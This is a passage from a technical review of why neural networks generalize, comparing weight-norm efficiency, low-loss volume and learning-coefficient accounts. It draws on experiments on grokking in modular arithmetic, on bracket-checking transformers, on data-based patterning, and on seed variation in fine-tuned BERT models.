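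In the simulation's model, a circuit used at strength w has norm w^(1/κ)P. Here P is its norm at strength 1, and κ describes how fast logits grow when all the weights grow together. Both circuits give the same logits on the training data, so the loss depends only on their combined strength and weight decay determines how they share it. For κ below 2, the best division between generalizer g and memorizer m is

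w_g / w_m = (P_m / P_g)^(2κ/(2−κ))

The simulation used κ = 1.2, which makes the exponent 3. For κ of 2 or more, the more efficient circuit produces the entire logit. For illustration, suppose that the generalizer's squared norm P_g² is always 500 and that each memorized example adds 0.5 to P_m².

| Training examples | Memorizer's squared norm | Generalizer's share of the logits, κ = 1.2 | Generalizer's share, κ = 3 |
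|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 125 | 11% | 0% |
| 500 | 250 | 26% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 0% or 100% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 74% | 100% |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 89% | 100% |

The critical size here is 1,000 examples. Since α does not appear in the ratio, stronger weight decay leaves the critical size unchanged.

Varma and colleagues drew two new predictions from the crossing. If a network that has grokked continues training on a dataset smaller than the critical size, it should go back to memorizing, which they call ungrokking. A network trained near the critical size might end with a mixture of both circuits and middling test accuracy, which they call semi-grokking. The theory permits semi-grokking but does not require it, as the last column of the table illustrates.

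### The experiments

Varma and colleagues tested these ideas on one-layer transformers that add modulo 113, a task with 12,769 possible pairs. To measure memorization alone, they trained networks on random labels. To measure generalization alone, they used large training sets and kept networks in which the Fourier algorithm accounted for more than 95% of the logits' norm. For logits of a given size, the memorizing networks needed a larger parameter norm as the training set grew, while the generalizing networks did not. However, results varied widely across seeds, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than the generalizing ones.

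Ungrokking also occurred when networks trained on all the pairs were then trained on a small subset. Their test accuracy fell from perfect to near zero, with a sharp transition as the subset got smaller. The accuracy curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. On most of nine other tasks, the transition also did not depend on weight decay.

Semi-grokking was harder to find. In 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training examples, at least six ended with clearly partial generalization, including one that settled at 83% test accuracy. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalizing fully.

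The critical dataset size depends on the weights from which training starts. A network trained from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, whereas networks that had already grokked kept about 70% with 800 to 1,000. Runs that started from grokked networks also reached a lower training loss than runs from random weights, so the random starts had missed a better solution. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size an oversimplified concept. The dependence on starting weights is also a problem for volume, since the volume and circuit efficiency accounts both rank solutions regardless of the starting weights.

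### The same crossing from volume

Ungrokking is not by itself evidence for efficiency over volume, because the low-loss volume of memorizing solutions also shrinks as data are added. Suppose a memorizing network guesses the answer to each new pair modulo 113. It has a 1 in 113 chance of being right, so each added example leaves about 1/113 of the memorizing volume. After D examples, memorizing solutions fill about 113^(−D) of weight space, while the generalizing volume stays the same. If random weights implemented the generalizing circuit with probability 10^(−2,053), the two volumes would be about equal at 1,000 examples.

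The coinciding curves for different strengths of weight decay don't distinguish between the accounts either. If multiplying all of a network's weights by a constant leaves its classifications unchanged, the share of weight space that computes each function doesn't depend on the width of the prior.

### Norm as height, volume as width

The two accounts are closely related because weight decay acts like a Gaussian prior. Suppose that each weight has a prior variance of σ². With n training examples and average loss L, the posterior density is proportional to

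exp(−nL − ‖θ‖²/2σ²) = exp(−n[L + ‖θ‖²/(2nσ²)])

Training with weight decay minimizes the quantity in brackets, with α = 1/(nσ²), so it moves toward the highest point of the posterior. For AdamW this is only approximate, because AdamW applies the decay separately from the rescaled gradient. The probability of a solution is the posterior density integrated over the solution's whole region, so it depends on both the height of the density and the width of the region.

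In a space with many dimensions, the point where a prior's density is highest can be far from where most of its probability lies. For 10,000 weights with σ = 1, the prior density is highest at a norm of zero, yet nearly every random draw has a norm close to 100, because there is far more space at that distance than near zero.

To compare two solutions A and B with equal loss, suppose that the loss around each rises with curvature h in k directions and is flat in the others. Let S be the squared norm at the smallest-norm point of each region, and ignore the slight shift that the prior causes. Integrating the posterior over each region gives

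log [P(A)/P(B)] ≈ (S_B − S_A)/(2σ²) + ½(k_B − k_A) log(1 + nhσ²)

The first term compares heights and the second compares widths. If the prior variance is fixed, the norm term stays constant while the width term grows with log n, as the free-energy formula describes, since k/2 is the LLC of such a region. If α is fixed, as it usually is in practice, the prior narrows as n grows. The norm term then grows in proportion to n, while the width term stays constant at ½(k_B − k_A) log(1 + h/α).

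The rankings conflict when the solution with the smaller norm needs more of its weights to be precise. Suppose A has squared norm 900 and 120 steep directions, B has squared norm 1,000 and 100 steep directions, and h = 1. Positive numbers in the table favour A.

| Training examples | Log odds for A, σ² fixed at 1 | Log odds for A, α fixed at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.7 | −21.2 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
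| 1,000 | −19.1 | 453.8 |

More data thus favour the wide solution when the prior is fixed and the low-norm solution when weight decay is fixed. Noise also matters, because at temperature T the norm term is divided by T while the width term is unchanged. With no noise, only height counts. Varma and colleagues trained on the whole training set at every step, which removes the noise from random batches, so efficiency should predict well in their experiments and volume may add little.

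Ranking circuits by norm and by volume will often give the same order. A circuit that uses few neurons leaves many weights that can shrink to zero, which lowers the norm, or vary freely, which adds volume. Norm and volume can also work together. When Zhang added regularization to the networks in the spiral experiment, the average test accuracy over the low-loss volume rose.

### Learning coefficients of the two solutions

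In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) compare the widths using LLCs. For networks with one hidden layer of K squared units, they describe grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a higher LLC to a generalizing one with a lower LLC. Their formula for the memorizing solution assumes that the first layer keeps its random starting weights and only the second layer learns, which gives

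p(2p − 1)/2 ≤ λ ≤ pK/2

The generalizing formula given earlier, λ = K(3p − 1)/2, lets both layers learn.

These formulas do not produce the order that Cullen and colleagues describe. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the values in their main experiment, the memorizing LLC is at most 27,136 and the generalizing LLC is 80,896. The comparison favors the memorizing solution because its formula leaves out every first-layer weight. The generalizing value is also too high for this task. It assumes 161,792 independent directions in which the loss rises quadratically, but the 2,809 pairs have only 148,877 output values in total. Cullen and colleagues present the generalizing value as a generic reference and note that a solution with fewer distinct units would have a lower LLC. That LLC would fall below the memorizing solution's upper bound only if the network had at most 343 distinct units.

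The evidence for a falling LLC comes from measurements. Averaged over 100 seeds, the LLC estimated from training data alone rose to a peak after the network had fitted that data, then fell as validation accuracy climbed. Total curvature, a more familiar measure of sharpness, followed the LLC through the transition but rose again afterwards while the LLC kept falling. Because training included a small amount of weight decay, the curves cannot be used to separate the effect of volume from that of weight norm.

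Cullen and colleagues also separate the question of which solution the posterior prefers from the question of when training reaches it. The free-energy formula describes how the preferred solution changes as the dataset grows, but the dataset stays the same size throughout a grokking run. The LLC can at most rank the solutions, and the optimizer determines the timing. In their experiments, larger learning rates reduced both the gap between training and validation accuracy, averaged over the run, and the peak LLC. They use singular learning theory to interpret this pattern, but they do not derive SGD's dynamics from it.

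### Measuring the volume directly

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, adapted the Wang–Landau method to the continuous weights of a one-layer transformer. They used it to estimate how much weight space each combination of training loss and test accuracy occupies. The task was arithmetic modulo 67, with half of the pairs used for training. To keep the volumes finite, they confined each layer's weights to roughly the range that normal training reaches. Volume within this range is a different measure from probability under the initialization distribution.

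For x + y and x² + y, networks trained with AdamW first memorized and then generalized. At the same low training loss, networks with high test accuracy filled far more of the parameter-space box than memorizing ones, and the volume did not dip between the two. For x³ + xy² + y, neither the trained networks nor the most common low-loss networks generalized.

Zhang and colleagues liken the memorizing network to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to settle into an orderly arrangement. Training lowers the loss so quickly that the network lands in a small region of weight space, where weak gradients slow its progress. Kozyrev (2024), in *How to explain grokking*, also uses thermodynamics, modelling SGD as a random walk. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) points out, however, that measuring entropy shows that generalizing solutions are accessible but not how training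 reaches them. A map with only two coordinates could also miss barriers in other directions.

On x + y and x² + y, volume correctly predicts the final solution but not the first one that training finds. Mingard and colleagues stopped most of their image-classification runs at the first perfect fit. Under that rule, the runs on x + y and x² + y would have stopped at memorization, because it is learned faster despite its much smaller volume.

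The weight norm accounts for much of the gap between trained networks and the most common networks at the same loss. When Zhang and colleagues held the norm at 30, grokking mostly disappeared and the trained networks stayed close to the most common ones at each loss, though the most common ones still generalized slightly better.

### Grokking without weight decay

Networks can also grok without weight decay, but more slowly, and the effect is often much harder to elicit. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest that some other effect also favours the generalizing circuit, and that the speed of the transition depends on the sum of that effect and weight decay. One candidate is that gradient descent tends to increase the margin relative to the weight norm, which Lyu and Li proved in 2019 for networks whose outputs scale as a power of the weights.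 Since this ratio is close to what efficiency measures, the efficiency account could hold without explicit weight decay. Varma and colleagues offer this extension as speculation.

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) gives a different explanation, in which a network first fits the data with nearly fixed features and generalizes later, when it learns features suited to the task. The paper also reports generalizing solutions with larger norms than memorizing ones. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that norm is the wrong measure of efficiency. They propose entropy instead, because an efficient solution leaves more weights free to vary.

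The optimizer WanD, built to support this view, uses noise and a running estimate of entropy to explore weight space more widely. Without weight decay, a network trained with WanD learned modular addition in about 2,000 steps, about as many as AdamW needed, with almost no delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. Its weight norm kept rising, to about 175. WanD is sensitive to its settings and unstable near generalization, and its creators have tested it only on arithmetic.

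These results refute the idea that a network must reach a small norm to generalize. They are weaker evidence against the efficiency explanation, because efficiency is a ratio of logits to norm. Without weight decay, training on cross-entropy keeps increasing the norm after the network has fitted the data, so a generalizing network can have a large norm and still be efficient. With κ = 3, doubling every weight multiplies the logits by eight. A decisive comparison would match memorizing and generalizing networks by logit size and then compare their norms.

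Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (*Grokking Can Be Steered*, 2026) found further exceptions by varying the learning rule, which is the method that computes each weight's learning signal plus the optimizer that applies it. Networks trained with the Nero optimizer grokked without weight decay, but Nero constrains the weights directly, so it still limits their size. Networks trained with four other rules, including one that kept only the sign of each gradient, fitted the training set but showed no generalization in 15,000 passes.

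Sager and colleagues then measured the norm of the weights in directions that don't affect the training outputs. It averaged between 5.3 and 8.5 under the rules that grokked and between 26 and 135 under those that only memorized. This fits the weight-decay account, in which decay shrinks these weights unless the learning signal maintains them. As with the always-black pixels, it also separates height from width, because Bayesian sampling would not shrink these weights. Within a single rule, however, the norm did not predict which runs would grok.

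### The same algorithm with more neurons

The main experiment by Sager and colleagues changed the circuit while keeping the algorithm the same. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units to add modulo 31, using Adam with weight decay. To measure how widely the first layer spreads its computation, they took the norm a_j of each neuron's outgoing weights and calculated an effective number of neurons:

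(Σ a_j)² / Σ a_j²

Four neurons with equal norms count as 4 effective neurons, while four with norms 3, 1, 0 and 0 count as 1.6. Ordinary training produced about 154 effective neurons and left about 84 of the 256 nearly unused.

Sager and colleagues then rescaled the gradient of each neuron's incoming weights to the same size for every neuron, without changing its direction. The effective number rose to about 254. Training loss stayed within a few percent of its original value, and test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. Measures based on each neuron's activity or its effect on the output also rose, though less completely. The algorithm was the same with and without rescaling. Fourier formulas fitted to each network's logits classified every held-out pair correctly, and the researchers found no sign of the pizza algorithm.

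This happens because weight decay counteracts the learning signal, so a neuron in these networks stays in use only if its signal is large enough relative to the decay on its weights. Rescaling each neuron's decay without changing the gradients spread the circuit as widely as equalizing the gradients did. When the researchers equalized the gradients but kept each neuron's original ratio of signal to decay, the circuit stayed concentrated. Switching to equal signals also spread the circuit of a concentrated network that had already grokked, within 300 passes and with test accuracy staying above 98%.

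Low-loss volume doesn't depend on the learning rule, so it cannot explain why the circuit's size changes with the rule. It might still explain why networks learned the Fourier algorithm under every rule that led to grokking, but Sager and colleagues did not measure volumes. The concentrated circuit may well have more volume, because the incoming weights of an unused neuron can vary without affecting the output. If so, equalizing the signals moved the network to a smaller region of parameter space without changing its algorithm.

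The difference between the circuits affects how quickly the networks learn a new task and how well they tolerate damage. The concentrated network learned subtraction in about 640 passes, partly by using its idle neurons, while the spread-out one took 1,540, slightly more than a new network. The spread-out network performed better when the researchers deleted neurons at random.

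## Bracket checking: counting or nesting

In the grokking experiments, only one of the two solutions generalized to the rest of the task. In a bracket-checking task, two rules work on both the training data and new strings of the same kind. Researchers have used this task to see which rule networks learn, and to try to influence which one they learn by changing the volume around each solution.

### Two rules for the same training data

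Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained transformers to label strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, counting from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones.

The counting and nesting rules disagree only on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. Li and colleagues left all such strings out of training and used 1,000 of them as a test.

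| String | Used for | Counting | Nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | Training | True | True |
| `(())))` | Training | False | False |
| `())(` | Testing | True | False |

The test strings are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that training included no strings of their kind. OOD accuracy is the share of these strings that a network labels false, so a network that follows the nesting rule perfectly scores 100% and one that counts scores 0%. Unlike the clock and the pizza, the two rules give different outputs on these strings, so researchers can tell which rule a network follows without inspecting its internals.

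### What 270 transformers learned

Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. For each combination they used five sets of starting weights and three data orders. The training set had 200,000 distinct strings, and each network saw every string five times. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind as the training strings.

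| Layers | Networks with 0% OOD accuracy | Networks with at least 90% | Weight decay favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 of 90 | 0 of 90 | Counting |
| 2 | 0 of 90 | 15 of 90 | Nesting |
| 3 | 5 of 90 | 13 of 90 | Counting |

The networks' answers formed clusters around the rules, but many networks followed the nesting rule only approximately, and just three labelled every test string false. A third cluster labelled a string true if it started with an opening bracket, a rule that Li and colleagues had not planned for. This rule would fail on the training data, so these networks must have used something else there. The cluster contained 18 of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay. With weight decay, every one-layer network counted. A forecast that compared only the volumes of counting and nesting would have missed the third cluster.

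The number of heads had no significant effect, but the seed did. Changing only the starting weights or only the data order sometimes moved OOD accuracy by more than 90 percentage points. This is compatible with the volume hypothesis, which is only about the share of runs that learn each algorithm across many runs.

The effect of weight decay is inconsistent with one rule always being simpler and regularization always favouring it. Li and colleagues conclude that the simplest rule depends on the hyperparameters. Volume could in principle explain the reversal between two and three layers, because depth changes the parameter-function map. Nesting would then need to occupy more volume than counting in two-layer networks and less in three-layer ones.

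The results also depend on when training stops. Networks that learned to count usually did so early, while those that learned nesting often did so long after they had fitted the training data. Only 53% of the networks had settled near either rule by the end of training, so longer training might have changed the share that learned each one.

*Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same transformers, also covers LSTMs. The LSTMs consistently learned the hierarchical rule, and all of them scored above 60% on the OOD strings. The training data alone therefore don't determine which rule a network learns.

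### Attention patterns as a forecast

Li and colleagues then tried to predict each network's rule from its behaviour on ordinary strings. An attention head determines how much the network draws on each position in its input. In some heads, the attention at the end of the string separated positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones up to that point from the rest. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% had OOD accuracy above 50%. These heads appeared in 68% of all the networks that passed this threshold.

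To test whether the heads implement the rule, Li and colleagues forced every head to attend equally to all earlier positions. Networks whose heads always focused on the violations became worse at rejecting the OOD strings. But most heads focused on violations only if the string also had more closing than opening brackets, and networks with these heads became better at rejecting the OOD strings. This second attention pattern predicts that a network will follow the nesting rule, even though the pattern makes the network worse at applying it.

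The next table compares forecasts for networks not used to fit the predictor. Each score is the chance that the method ranks a random nesting network above a random non-nesting one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Information used | Randomly held-out networks | Unseen depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
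| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The hyperparameters give the best forecast when the predictor was trained on networks with the same settings, but they are almost useless for new settings. A volume estimate would be most valuable for new settings, where it would have to beat 0.75.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. The training examples all fit both a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and a hierarchical rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary. The rules differ on "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the linear rule moves "doesn't" and the hierarchical rule moves "does". The models all had the same architecture and differed essentially only in their seeds, yet they split into two clusters.

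Fifty-nine of the 79 models had a head that focused on the main auxiliary. About 76% of those 59 favoured the hierarchical rule, and they made up 85% of all the models that favoured it, which implies a total of about 53. Disabling the heads left behaviour essentially unchanged. These models would suit a test of volume because one architecture produced both rules, with about twice as many models favouring the hierarchical one, but the study did not measure volumes.

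### Steering the choice with training data

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried to control which bracket rule a network learns. The free-energy formula implies that if two solutions have equal loss, adding data that raise the LLC of one should make the other more common.

They needed to know how each training string affects the LLC, which they measured with a quantity called a susceptibility. It comes from physics, where it describes how strongly a material responds to a small disturbance, such as a magnetic field. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, explain that one can calculate this response from the system's random fluctuations without disturbing it. For a string x, the calculation is

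χ_x = −Cov(L, ℓ_x − L)

where L is the average training loss, ℓ_x is the loss on x, and the covariance is over weights sampled near a trained network. A positive value means that giving x more weight in the data should increase the average loss of the sampled weights, which is what the LLC estimate is based on.

The experiment had five steps.

1. Wang and Murfet took 30 of Li and colleagues' networks, with two or three layers, and measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 random training strings in each.
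2. They averaged the results over the three networks with the highest OOD accuracy (all about 91%) and over the three with the lowest (11% or less). They then looked for strings with a large difference between the two averages.
3. The strings that should raise the LLC of nesting most were "almost nested", such as `(())()))`, a valid string followed by two extra closing brackets. Those that should raise the LLC of counting were harder to describe. The most extreme were true strings with no obvious pattern, so Wang and Murfet used false strings that were nearly as extreme. These "almost equal" strings, such as `))()`, have two brackets too many of one kind and tend to have closing brackets ahead for most of their length.
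4. They built two new training sets. For the Almost Nested set, they replaced 36,600 of the 100,000 false strings with two copies each of 18,300 almost nested strings. For the Almost Equal set, they removed 67,100 false strings and added four copies each of 19,000 almost equal ones.
5. They trained 100 new networks on each of the three sets, using ten seeds and ten data orders.

Both rules give the same label to every added string, so the new data don't directly indicate which rule the network should use on the OOD strings, but the outcome still changed.

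| Training set | Intended effect | Mean OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| Almost Nested | Raise the LLC of nesting | 0.004 |
| Almost Equal | Raise the LLC of counting | 0.497 |

On the Almost Nested set, all 100 networks learned to count. The Almost Equal set moved the results towards nesting, but less strongly. Wang and Murfet attribute the difference to how common each kind of string already was. About 0.5% of randomly generated strings are almost nested and 3.7% are almost equal, so adding almost nested strings changes the data more.

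### The LLC prediction that failed

To check whether the LLCs had changed as planned, Wang and Murfet also estimated them for 15 existing three-layer networks on each training set. On the Almost Nested set, the LLC rose substantially for networks that follow the nesting rule and hardly changed for those that count, as predicted.

On the Almost Equal set, the LLC should have risen for the counting networks. Instead it fell for all the networks, and most for the nesting ones. The gap still moved in favour of nesting, so the training results agree with the formula, but the predicted mechanism was wrong. This weakens the experiment as a test, because Wang and Murfet would have had to measure the LLCs on the new data to know why the intervention should work.

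They suggest the changes to the data may have been too large. Susceptibilities describe the effect of an infinitesimal change, but the share of almost equal strings among the false strings rose from a few percent to about 70%.

A second possible reason would apply even to tiny changes. The susceptibility tracks the loss on the original data, but the LLC on the new set depends on the new loss. Suppose a network has one weight w and loss w², which has an LLC of 1/2, and an added string has loss 2w². The new loss is a steeper parabola, which keeps the sampled weights closer to zero, so the original loss falls on average and the susceptibility is negative. But the LLC is still 1/2, because steepness doesn't affect it. A susceptibility can therefore predict a change in the LLC that doesn't happen.

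A follow-up, *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion weights. Reward models score answers, and this one was biased towards long and richly formatted ones. Retraining on reweighted data raised its accuracy by 14.2 percentage points on comparisons where style favours the wrong answer, but lowered it by 44.1 points on one set of easy safety questions. The linear approximation isn't guaranteed to hold for changes of this size, so Wang and colleagues chose the strength of the intervention by trying several values. The result shows that susceptibilities can help to select training data for a large model, but it provides little evidence about volume because the targets were benchmark losses, not LLCs.

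### Turning LLCs into odds

The free-energy formula also predicts how often each rule should appear. With equal losses and lower-order terms ignored, the odds of counting against nesting are

P(counting) / P(nesting) ≈ n^(λ_nesting − λ_counting)

With a million examples, an LLC gap of 1 gives odds of about a million to one. The original training set produced something much closer to an even split. If every network either counted or nested perfectly, a mean OOD accuracy of 0.310 would correspond to roughly 70% counting and 30% nesting. The gap that gives this split is

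log(70/30) / log(1,000,000) ≈ 0.85 / 13.8 ≈ 0.06

Using the 200,000 distinct strings instead of the million presentations raises it only to 0.07. An even split, roughly what the Almost Equal set produced, requires a gap of zero. Odds of 99 to 1 in favour of counting require a gap of only 0.33, so a modest rise in the LLC of nesting would be enough to explain the Almost Nested result.

The measured LLCs are therefore consistent with the direction of both shifts, but they can't confirm the original 70:30 mixture. Wang and Murfet did not convert them into predicted shares, which would require estimates accurate to a few hundredths. Carroll and colleagues accepted drift of up to 2%, which is 0.2 for an LLC of 10. Wang and Murfet's sampler also let the loss rise about 2,000 times further above its minimum than a posterior for 200,000 examples would, so it measured a much wider neighbourhood than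 the one that determines the odds.

The terms the calculation ignores are just as important at this scale. A constant factor of 2.3 between the two volumes would produce a 70:30 split with no LLC gap. If nesting solutions occupy more separate regions of weight space than counting solutions, that also changes the odds without changing the LLC of any single network.

The losses would have to match very closely too. The loss term in the formula is the difference in total loss over the training set, so a difference of 0.85 on a single string out of 200,000 can turn even odds into 70:30. Accuracy of 99% or more doesn't guarantee such a close match.

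Changing the amount of data would give a better test, because constant factors cancel. If the losses are equal, doubling the number of distinct strings should multiply the odds by 2 raised to the power of the LLC gap. A 70:30 split would become about 82:18 with a gap of 1, but only about 71:29 with a gap of 0.06.

### Gradients as a rival explanation

All of this assumes that SGD finds the solutions that the posterior favours. Wang and Murfet state in a footnote that this "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem", and they regard their retraining results as further evidence for it. But changing the training data also changes the gradients at every step, which could affect the outcome even if volume plays no role.

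The added strings suggest how these shifts happen. In the almost nested string `(())()))`, closing brackets outnumber opening ones at only the last two of eight positions. Such a string provides little training signal for a network that checks for violations along the way, so the gradient should favour relying on the final count. In the almost equal string `))()`, closing brackets outnumber opening ones at every position, while the final count is off by only two. A network can reduce its loss on this string by becoming more sensitive to violations, which is a step towards nesting. This explanation predicts the direction of both shifts, including the one for which the LLC prediction failed, but nobody has tested it by measuring the gradients.

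A simpler model proves that data can steer SGD even when volume stays the same. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, trained linear networks to copy their input, using labels with added random noise. In the smallest version, the network multiplies its input by two numbers, u and v, so it copies perfectly whenever uv = 1. All these solutions have the same expected loss. SGD first reaches the curve uv = 1 and then drifts along it to u = v = 1 or u = v = −1, where the expected squared gradient on a single example,

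4(u² + v²)

is smallest.

With more inputs, changing how a fixed total amount of noise was divided among the outputs changed which solutions SGD found, as Arditi and colleagues had predicted from the gradients. This division doesn't affect the expected loss of any weight setting, so every low-loss volume stayed the same. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) describes a related model in which SGD moves towards sharper solutions even though much flatter ones are available. Switching to full-batch gradient descent stops this movement.

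This effect may be weak in the bracket task because the labels contain no noise and the gradients become small once a network fits the data. But the gradients before that point could still determine which rule the network learns.

Sampling the posterior on each of the three training sets would show whether the share of nesting solutions changes as it does under SGD. Another option is to find strings that raise the LLC of nesting when added to the training set, but whose gradients favour nesting early in training. More of the retrained networks should then learn to count if volume decides the outcome, and fewer if the early gradients do.

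## Language models that differ only by random seed

In the bracket experiments, changing only the seed could change which of the two rules a transformer learned. Networks trained on English behave similarly, and researchers have repeated some of these training runs often enough to count the outcomes. The volume hypothesis makes predictions about such counts.

### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large body of text. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a narrower task, in this case judging whether one sentence implies another, using a dataset called MNLI. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights, but each had different random starting weights in the small classifier on top of BERT and saw the examples in a different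 order.

On new MNLI examples the copies were almost equally accurate, and two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that penalizes shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "implied" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. It fails on "the doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The HANS rows below cover only pairs on which this shortcut gives the wrong answer.

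| Test pairs | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| New MNLI examples | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0% | 66.2% | 19% |
| HANS, with a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| HANS, passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% |

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss surface has many local minima that attract the network equally, so small chance differences determine which one it reaches. They expected that repeating BERT's pretraining as well would increase the variation.

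In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. Their experiments included models pretrained with different seeds, and the effect of the pretraining seed persisted after fine-tuning.

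### Basins and strategies

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, asked whether copies that generalize alike also lie in the same part of weight space. They took McCoy and colleagues' 100 networks and drew a straight line between the weights of each pair:

θ = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1

Juneja and colleagues then measured the loss on MNLI at steps along the line. If the loss rises in the middle, a barrier separates the two networks. They grouped the networks by the highest barrier on any stretch of the line and found two clusters, one of 88 networks and one of 12. The clusters differed little in accuracy on MNLI, averaging 84.4% and 83.9%. On the HANS pairs where the word-overlap shortcut fails, they averaged 30.1% and 9.6%. Networks in the smaller cluster behaved as if word order didn't matter. Cluster membership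 predicted accuracy on these pairs much better than the sharpness of the minimum did.

Juneja and colleagues call each cluster a basin, meaning a region whose members are joined by straight lines without a barrier, which is different from a basin of attraction. Sorting the networks by basin matches sorting them by strategy only loosely, although *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) treats the two as essentially equivalent. Networks near the edge of the larger cluster behave a little like those in the smaller one. Points on the line between two shortcut-using networks also have a lower loss on HANS than either network, so the smaller basin contains better solutions than the ones training found there.

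The boundary between the basins also disappears if the path can bend, since Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths of nearly constant MNLI loss from one cluster to the other. Both strategies could therefore belong to a single neighbourhood in Scherlis and Belrose's sense, a connected patch of low loss. The volume of that neighbourhood would not indicate which strategy a model is more likely to learn.

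Networks along these curved paths mostly did badly on HANS. Juneja and colleagues conclude that gradient descent finds the better strategy even though the low-loss region contains many networks that rely on shortcuts. If those networks also fill most of the region, this is evidence against the volume hypothesis, because 88 of the 100 runs ended in the better cluster. But the paths don't show whether they do, because a curve has no volume and the networks along a few curves may not be typical of the region around them.

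The clusters also depend on how the model was pretrained and fine-tuned. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer, generalized better on HANS and showed no clear clusters. Training BERT's classifier alone before fine-tuning the whole network also largely removed the clusters. On a third dataset, about whether sentences are grammatical, one of 48 networks fell outside the main basin, and it generalized best.

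In a later study, *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made extremely small changes to otherwise identical training runs. Early in training, these changes reliably sent the runs towards different minima, but the effect faded quickly as training went on. They measured the barriers between runs both directly and after reordering one network's units to match the other's. Barriers between runs are therefore common, and telling whether two runs also use different strategies requires a behavioural test such as HANS.

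### Training data that split the seeds

BERT's fine-tuning data came from ordinary text, so nobody controlled how strongly the data favoured each strategy. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) controlled this in *Sometimes I am a Tree*. They trained transformers from scratch, with 50 seeds for each dataset. The networks learned to turn statements into questions, using data that McCoy, Frank and Linzen created in 2018. The linear and hierarchical rules described earlier both fit the training questions. The networks also had to copy statements word for word, and only these statements differed between datasets.

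Some statements had a clause in the middle, as in "the keys that unlock the cabinet are here", which linguists call centre embedding. In the others, the clause came at the end. Every network answered ordinary test questions perfectly, but none of the 50 learned the hierarchical rule without centre-embedded statements. When all the statements were centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured that rule.

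With a mixture of statements, runs with different seeds gave different results. When 10% of the statements had their clause at the end, for instance, the runs that settled ended near either 0% or 100% accuracy on the questions that distinguish the rules. Other runs never settled, and their accuracy on those questions swung widely during training while their accuracy on ordinary questions stayed perfect. The results also depended on how many sentence structures the statements used. With fewer than five, the networks memorized the statements, with 5 to 20 they were unstable, and with at least 50 they reliably settled on a rule.

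The statements contain no questions, so they don't show the network which question rule to use. Volume could still explain their effect. A network that already tracks clauses to copy them may need fewer precisely set weights to add the hierarchical rule, which would give that rule more volume. Gradients could also produce the effect if features learned for copying make the hierarchical rule quicker to learn.

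Qin and colleagues object to an earlier Bayesian account by Ahuja and colleagues, in which transformers favour the hierarchical rule because it is simpler. They say it explains neither why networks learn that rule late nor why seeds disagree. The late learning is a real difficulty, since a posterior doesn't specify when during training a network learns a rule. The disagreement between seeds is a weaker objection, because a posterior that gives one rule 70% of the probability implies that 30% of runs will learn something else.

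The unstable runs could also test whether SGD behaves like a Bayesian sampler. A sampler that moves freely between two regions spends time in each in proportion to its probability. If SGD did the same, the share of time an unstable run spends near each rule would match the share of seeds that end there. Qin and colleagues measured accuracy every 2,000 steps, which is the kind of data this comparison needs. The falling learning rate would complicate the comparison because the temperature falls with it.

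### Repeating pretraining

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studies how the random seed affects pretraining. It adds 45 newly trained language models to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy on standard benchmarks was similar across seeds, except for two runs of the largest model in which the loss suddenly spiked.

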